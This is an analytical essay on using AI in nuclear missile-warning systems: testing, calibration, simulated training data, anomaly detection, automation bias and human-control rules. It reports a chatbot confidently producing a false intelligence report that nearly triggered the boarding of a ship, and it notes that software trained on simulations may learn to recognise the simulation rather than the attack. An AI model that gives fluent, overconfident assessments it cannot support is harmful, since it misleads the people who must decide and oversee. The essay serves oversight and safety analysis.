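Detecting a rocket's plume is the easiest task to test. The retired satellites recorded launches in Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, and also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Engineers can train software on some launches and fires and test it on others. They can test tracking the same way, by comparing each missile's predicted landing point with the actual one. Crews add to these records every month as they experience conventional attacks.

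Another advantage of fault diagnosis is that engineers can cause faults on purpose. They can disconnect a radar, corrupt a message or install a bad chip on a test system, then check whether the software detects the fault. Agahi suggests using AI to look for strange sensor readings that point to a malfunction. Some faults can be caught without AI. A one-line rule that compared outgoing reports with the sensors' detections would have exposed the false report of 2,020 missiles in June 1980.

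Removing false tracks could help crews substantially. Removing 80 percent of them would leave about 43 tracks a day to consider instead of about 217. The chance that any one track was real would rise from 1 in 1,201 to 1 in 241, and crews might pay closer attention if targets were less rare.

The trial is weaker evidence that the software never discards a real missile. If its 100,000 tracks had the usual mixture, only about 83 were real. By the rule of three, losing none of 83 is compatible with a long-run loss rate of up to 3/83, or about 3.6 percent. The Space Force may have included many more real tracks, which would lower that limit. Engineers can settle the question by testing the software on more launches.

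Machines can also help by being consistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a simple statistical model to predict each clinician's judgments. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. They had no extra knowledge, but they applied each clinician's method the same way every time, which the clinicians did not. A model of a good warning officer's judgments about faults might outperform the officer at the end of a long shift.

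The other promised benefit is faster *fusion*, the combining of data from different sensors. FORGE will process all the satellite data centrally and later add ground radars, so that officers can quickly match an infrared detection to a radar track. This would save part of the few minutes a president has. In its call, the Pentagon also asks for a record of where each piece of data came from, which could help an officer see that two reports share a source.

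But central processing could weaken two-sensor confirmation. If one program processes both the satellite and radar data, a bug in it could produce a false missile in both reports. As the earlier example showed, the radar's report would then lose most of its value even if such bugs were rare. A direct line from some sensors that bypassed the new software, like the one the Strategic Air Command had in 1980, would provide a check on the software.

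### Measuring calibration

A certainty rating, such as the 99.9 percent given in the 1960 moon alarm, helps an officer only if it is calibrated, and engineers can test whether it is.

Suppose that a machine gives each event a probability *p*. It is calibrated if, for every value of *p*,

P(event happens | machine gives *p*) = *p*

To measure this, engineers take cases the software did not train on, group them by the probability it gave, and count how often the event happened in each group. The figures in this table are invented.

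| Probability the machine gives | Cases | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% that a track is a missile | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| 10% that a track is a missile | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| 50% that a track is a missile | 600 | 270 | 45% |
| 90% that a track is a missile | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| 90% that a nuclear attack is under way | 0 | 0 | No result |

A common summary, the *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between the first column and the last, weighted by the number of cases. For the four rows about missiles it is

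(8,000 × 0 + 1,000 × 2 + 600 × 5 + 400 × 5) / 10,000 = 0.7 percentage points

The average looks excellent, but mostly because 8,000 of the tracks were easy. The machine's 90 percent estimates are five percentage points too high. A commander who acts only on high estimates should consider that error and ignore the average.

The row for nuclear attacks has no result because there have been no real attacks to count. Checking a 90 percent rating even to within ten percentage points either way would take about 35 alarms with that rating. If the machine were well calibrated, about 31 of them would be nuclear attacks.

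Past false alarms cannot show whether a machine's high estimates of the chance of attack are well calibrated. If the machine had given 90 percent to any of those alarms, none would have turned out to be a real attack, and it would look badly calibrated. Only an estimate of zero for every alarm fits the historical record perfectly, so an engineer who tuned a machine to be as well calibrated as possible on that record would produce one that never reported an attack.

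The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that governments may no longer be able to assume they can adequately test the technology in their nuclear systems. This seems too pessimistic for plume detection, which can be tested on plenty of launches. But the assumption was never sound for judging whether a nuclear attack has begun, even before AI.

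### When conditions change

A machine that is calibrated in one setting can be badly wrong in another. Suppose that it learned its figures in peacetime, when there are 1,200 false tracks for each real one, and that it gives a certain track a 50 percent chance of being a missile. Then a war starts, and there are only 12 false tracks for each real one. The evidence from the track is the same, but the odds should change:

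new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

= 1 × (1/12) / (1/1,200) = 100

Odds of 100 to 1 are about 99 percent, so the machine's 50 percent is far too low. An engineer can correct this if she knows the new share of real tracks, and if real and false tracks still look the way they did. In a conventional war, a crew could estimate the new share within days by counting. For a nuclear attack, the share would have to come from someone's judgment about the enemy.

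Confidence figures are harder to correct when the data themselves look different. In 2019 researchers at Google tested image-recognition software on increasingly blurred or distorted pictures. The software's confidence became less reliable as the distortion grew, and good calibration on the original pictures did not guarantee good calibration on the distorted ones. Combining several separately trained networks gave the best results, though these also got worse. Warning data could change far more in a nuclear war. The enemy might destroy some radars and jam others, or use new missiles that are fainter on radar and can maneuver. Engineers can blur old data or remove a radar from it to see how quickly the calibration fails. This test would be valuable, but it would cover only the changes that the engineers think of.

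### Training on simulated attacks

Without real nuclear attacks to train software on, engineers can simulate them. They calculate how hundreds of missiles would fly and what each sensor would detect, then train the software on the results. In its call, the Pentagon favors companies that can generate or use such *synthetic data* and companies that can test their software on "representative operational test cases," although nobody knows what would be representative of a nuclear attack.

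Simulation can combine conditions that have never occurred together, such as a large raid during a solar storm with two radars out of action. Pilots in the Delft experiment coped better after varied practice, and varied simulations might help software similarly.

If every attack in the training data is simulated and every harmless example is real, the software can get a perfect score by learning to recognize simulations. For example, if the simulated noise is slightly too smooth, the software might use that smoothness to identify attacks. A real attack would lack it, so the software might classify the attack as harmless. It might also have classified the alarm of November 1979 as an attack with high confidence, because the data on the screens came from a simulated attack.

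Engineers can reduce this risk by simulating harmless events too, or by adding simulated missiles to recordings from real sensors. But the simulation's writer still has to invent the enemy's plan. Software trained only on massive attacks may give a low probability to a small one, for much the same reason that Petrov did, and it will still pass its tests if the same writer produces the test cases.

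The writer of the simulation also decides how often attacks happen in it. Suppose that half of the simulated ten-minute periods contain an attack, and that the machine later gives a live alarm a 99.9 percent chance of being one. That figure combines evidence favoring an attack by 999 to 1 with even starting odds, which nobody believes are realistic. With the earlier illustrative odds for quiet times, the same evidence would make the chance of an attack about 0.001 percent. With the odds for the severe crisis, it would be about 9 percent. An officer who saw "99.9 percent" on a screen could not know this unless the display also showed the starting assumption.

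### Flagging departures from normal

*Anomaly detection* needs no examples of attacks, because engineers train the software only on ordinary events, such as test launches, reflected sunlight and falling debris. The software scores how unusual each new event is compared with these, and flags any event whose score passes a threshold. This resembles the skill of the firefighter who left the burning house after sensing that something was wrong.

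Flagging unusual events is a good way to find faults. A radar that suddenly reports objects at impossible speeds will stand out whether or not engineers have seen that fault before. The method is much weaker at finding attacks, because many harmless events are unusual too. If the software flagged the strangest 0.1% of the 6,500 events each month, crews would receive about 78 flags a year, and on the record so far, none would have been a nuclear attack.

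The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was harmless but unfamiliar, so an anomaly detector would probably have flagged it, correctly. The officers would still have needed to find out what it was. Engineers could then add the launch to the detector's normal examples, which would help with similar launches.

An attack might also look ordinary for several minutes if it began with one missile from a common test area. The trick of lulling officers with many harmless launches could work on software as well. The Pentagon's call favors software that can support continual retraining, and software retrained on those launches would come to classify them as normal. A person would have to review new training data for this kind of deception before it is used.

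Anomaly scores can also be wrong in ways people would not expect. In 2018 researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained several kinds of software on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested the software on pictures of house numbers. It rated the house numbers as more typical of its training data than the animals and vehicles. Measuring how probable an event looks is therefore not enough, and engineers would have to test a detector on many kinds of strange event before relying on it.

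Some events will resemble neither the ordinary record nor any simulated attack. For these, the most accurate display would list which sensors had detected something, how well each was working, and where the objects seemed to be going, but leave the probability of a nuclear attack blank. In its call, the Pentagon asks for a confidence score with every output, so a company that wants the contract has a reason to give a probability even for these events.

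## How far people should trust a machine's warning assessment

If a warning system gives a probability of attack for every event, the officers on duty must decide how far to rely on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on why people rely too much on some machines and too little on others. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to *misuse*, relying on a machine in conditions that violate its assumptions, and too little leads to *disuse*, rejecting a machine that could have helped.

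Calibrated trust is different from calibrated probability. Operators could ignore a machine's perfectly calibrated figures or completely trust meaningless ones.

### Trust earned on the wrong events

According to Lee and See, people rely on trust when a machine is too complex to understand fully or when something unexpected happens. A nuclear alarm would probably involve both.

Suppose a crew works with new software for two years and sees it assess 6,500 possible missile events a month, or 156,000 in all. If nearly all the assessments were right, the crew would have excellent grounds for trusting the software on the next flare or test launch, but none for trusting it to recognize a nuclear attack, because nobody can check its calibration on attacks that have never happened. Both kinds of assessment would appear on the same screen, though, and an officer who has found one reliable for years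 will probably trust the other too.

A warning system that rarely fails could make *automation bias* worse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. An officer might act on a false alarm, or overlook a missile because no alarm sounded. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Stanislav Petrov doubted his computer in 1983 partly because he had spent years dealing with its faults, and operators of a machine that rarely fails have little chance to gain that experience.

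The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgment. For example, Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian before the crew shot it down. So a rule that officers should always be suspicious of the computer would not be safe either.

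### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, used advice when identifying military aircraft (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants learned to tell friendly planes from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practiced five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more planes, which were partly hidden. After most of these judgments, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in training, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

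People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving its advice. The figure was 25 percent for people with some background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident in it, but learn its limits as they gain more.

The pattern is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence that people gave up sound judgments for bad advice. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five planes right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to accept help.

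Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time and the civilians 11.6 percent. The paper's table of averages gives higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, with a similar proportional gap. The cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person mattered little to the cadets.

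The paper interprets this as better calibrated trust and suggests military education may be the reason. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying planes. They got 77 percent right in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and people who can identify a plane themselves have less reason to change their answer. If this skill explains much of the gap, the result is more encouraging for fault diagnosis, where warning crews have real skill, than for judging whether a nuclear attack has begun, where even the best officer would be in the civilians' position.

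The cadets' attention to testing could also mislead them in a warning center. In the favorable description, the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions." Good warning software would likewise have been extensively tested and trained to detect missiles. An officer who sensibly gave weight to testing, as the cadets did, might then trust the software about a nuclear attack, unless someone pointed out that the testing had not covered one.

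Chatbots may have made people less careful. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found people spending less and less time checking chatbots' answers, and relying on those answers even when they knew they were wrong. A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot had much the same effect on its users as evidence that agreed with them, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth."

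Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" strategies that help them spot rare exceptions. If this happened to warning crews, they would lose a real skill at recognizing sensor faults. They have no such skill at recognizing nuclear attacks, because no alert has ever been real, but relying on the machine could still weaken their habit of asking what the sensors had detected.

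### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship. On September 18, CNN revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

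*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst for Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Because the report had the usual format, it looked like ordinary intelligence work. The false figures of June 1980 had likewise reached the command posts in the format of a genuine attack message.

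U.S. military aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board a Chinese ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind a report about the ship's cargo. They learned that a chatbot had been involved and called off the operation. One of CNN's four sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war," though CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

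The account rests on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the commands that reporters contacted had commented when the first stories appeared. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that it is unclear from the account exactly how officials found the error, but he still calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. This may be true of the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer. It fits the commanders much less well, because they apparently believed they were reading a person's work and so could not adjust their trust to account for a machine.

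Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while knowing less about where the data came from.

The officials who caught the error had more time than a president would have during a missile warning. A cargo ship moves slowly, and commanders could recall the aircraft and troops until the boarding began. If a president had eight minutes to decide, nobody could trace a report back to an analyst's conversation with a chatbot in time.

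### What human control leaves open

In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, called it a "valuable first step" in June 2026 and thought much work remained.

This commitment addresses the danger that a machine might launch nuclear weapons without anyone's approval. That danger is worth ruling out, and a public promise lets other countries hold a government to it. But a president who believed a false assessment and ordered a launch would be in full control as the two governments define it.

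American military policy has a similar gap. The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and its personnel to use appropriate judgment. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to build an "AI-first" force and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers," according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN's story at length. Officials told CNN that the United States could not risk falling behind China. Faster adoption need not conflict with the principles, but CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for checking what AI produces, so "appropriate judgment" depends on the habits of each office.

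Human approval did not prevent an American strike from hitting an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war and killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets and that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Early findings suggest that outdated data still labeled the building a military site. If so, the people who approved the strike may have followed the rules while relying on the same bad data as the software.

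The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean if leaders depended on AI assessments, or if AI sped up events so much that they had to depend on them. It wants each nuclear-armed country to carry out independent reviews of how AI could lead to accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. Slovic and Lin (2026) go further in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, arguing that current AI could lead to nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information and amplifying the weaknesses of human judgment, even if it never recommended a strike.

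Slovic and Lin argue that more accurate information would not be enough. In one part of the survey about a war with Iran, 31.6 percent of one group of Americans supported a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 percent of another group supported one that would kill two million. The respondents had correct figures for the scenario, but support was only slightly lower when the death toll was twenty times higher. Slovic and Lin also imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, but a worried official has to guess what the movement means and suspects that the enemy is preparing something.

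The survey asked members of the public about striking first, so it is only indirect evidence of how a president would respond to a warning. But Slovic and Lin are right that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard. It was a weak one even before AI, because presidents have always had to depend on assessments they could not check. However, a president on a conference call can ask NORAD's commander why he is confident and hear him hesitate, whereas software can generate a fluent explanation of its figure whether or not the figure is sound.

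Designers and commanders can require that a human make the decision, and they can also set rules for how a machine's assessment reaches that person.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A display of what each sensor detected would let the officer draw the conclusion. In the ship case, commanders would have received the information about the manifest along with the chatbot's conclusion, clearly labeled as coming from a chatbot. Someone might then have asked a specialist about the cargo before any aircraft took off.

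Officers have little time during an alarm to review raw evidence. They can read four lines about sensors in a few seconds, but they cannot weigh dozens of features for each of 300 tracks. Software also combines weak cues more consistently than people do. If officers had to judge which tracks were false from the raw evidence alone, they would probably make more mistakes than if they saw the software's verdict, including mistakes about real missiles. Withholding the verdict makes more sense when officers are judging whether an attack is under way, because no test has shown that software does this better than people.

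Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs encourage people to question a machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, so more explanation is not always better. An officer can telephone to check a report that reads "Infrared satellite: 12 launches. Radar in position and working: none", but cannot check a page of reasoning about enemy intentions that way.

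Officers could also record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. This would take a few seconds and preserve any disagreement for their superiors to see. Those experiments cannot show whether answering first reduces automation bias, because every participant did so. It would be easy to test this with warning crews on simulated faults.

### Keeping an independent channel

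Some sensor data should reach the command posts without passing through the software that produces the assessment. At least one officer should read those data and report on them before seeing the machine's conclusion, because an officer who already knows the conclusion may look for signs that support it.

According to Keating, Palantir changed its targeting software after the Minab strike so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This may catch some outdated records, but the same system can repeat its mistake on a second review, so this is a weaker check than a review by a separate person with separate data.

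A separate channel needs its own equipment and staff, and it will have faults of its own. It also creates the problem of what to do when the two channels disagree. Suppose that each would detect 95 percent of real attacks, that their errors are independent, and that officers treat an attack as confirmed only if both report it. The chance that both would detect a real attack is

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90

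Requiring both channels to agree raises the share of real attacks that go unconfirmed from 5 percent to about 10 percent, but it makes false confirmations much rarer. That trade is worthwhile for a decision to launch, which nobody can reverse, but not for moving leaders to safety. Commanders could require both channels before telling a president that an attack is confirmed, and let either one trigger harmless precautions.

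### Letting the machine doubt but never confirm

Under a stricter rule, officers could use the machine's output to lower their confidence in an alarm but never to raise it. This rule fits what engineers can test, because they can cause faults on purpose to see whether the machine detects them, but they can't cause a nuclear attack. It would also prevent the machine's output from making officers more confident that a convincing simulation, like the one in November 1979, was real.

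The risk is that the software will report a real attack as a fault. In the severe crisis from the earlier example, one alarm made an attack 62 percent likely. Suppose the software reports a fault in 90 percent of false alarms and 5 percent of real attacks. All these figures are illustrative.

| What the officer knows | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| Alarm only | 62% |
| Alarm, and the software reports a fault | 8% |
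| Alarm, and the software reports a fault, but half of real attacks would look like faults | 48% |
| Alarm, and the software reports no fault | 94% |

A report of a fault lowers the chance of attack to 8 percent, which is a strong reason to hold fire but not to dismiss the warning. That figure assumes the software would mistake only 5 percent of real attacks for faults. An enemy who knew the rule would try to make an attack look like a malfunction, perhaps by corrupting data from one sensor as the missiles rose. If half of real attacks would look like faults, the report hardly changes the odds.

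The last row shows a problem with the rule. Officers who know that the software usually detects faults will treat the lack of a fault report as a sign that the attack is real. In this example they would be right, since the chance of attack rises to 94 percent. The machine would then be confirming alarms without displaying the word "confirmed." The lack of a report would also mislead officers whenever an alarm came from a kind of fault that the engineers had not tested.

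The rule can limit what procedures allow, even though it cannot control what officers believe. A commander could forbid anyone to count the lack of a fault report as one of the two sources needed to confirm an attack. Procedures could also specify that a fault report delays a launch but does not cancel precautions. If the software wrongly reported a fault during a real attack, the country might lose its silo missiles, but its leaders and airborne command posts would have a better chance of surviving, and its submarines could still retaliate. The rule is much riskier for a country whose forces could not survive a first strike.

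### Stating what nobody has tested

The easiest rule to adopt is to print the limits of the testing next to the assessment. A display might read, "Missile detection: tested on 4,000 launches. Nuclear attack: never tested." This may help some users, since the cadets relied less on an adviser when they learned that its testing was incomplete, but the same information barely affected the civilians. A president is more likely to respond like the civilians, so an officer should also state the limits aloud during the briefing.

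The label would also be true during a real attack, when it would give a president a reason to disbelieve a correct assessment. This risk is hard to avoid, since the only alternative is to let him think the figure has more support than it does. He should be told at the same time that the satellites and radars have proved reliable on real launches. Otherwise, his doubt about the attack probability might make him doubt the detection of the missiles too, which would reverse the original mistake of extending trust in the detection to the probability.

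A label can also lose its effect if officers see it on every shift. It could help to train crews on a simulator whose software is usually right about missiles but sometimes badly wrong about attacks. If the 2016 review's finding about varied accuracy applies to warning crews, seeing such failures would make them more likely to check the software's output. Instructors would have to limit the failures to the kind of judgment that nobody has tested, because a crew that saw the software fail at everything might start ignoring it even on the faults it diagnoses well.
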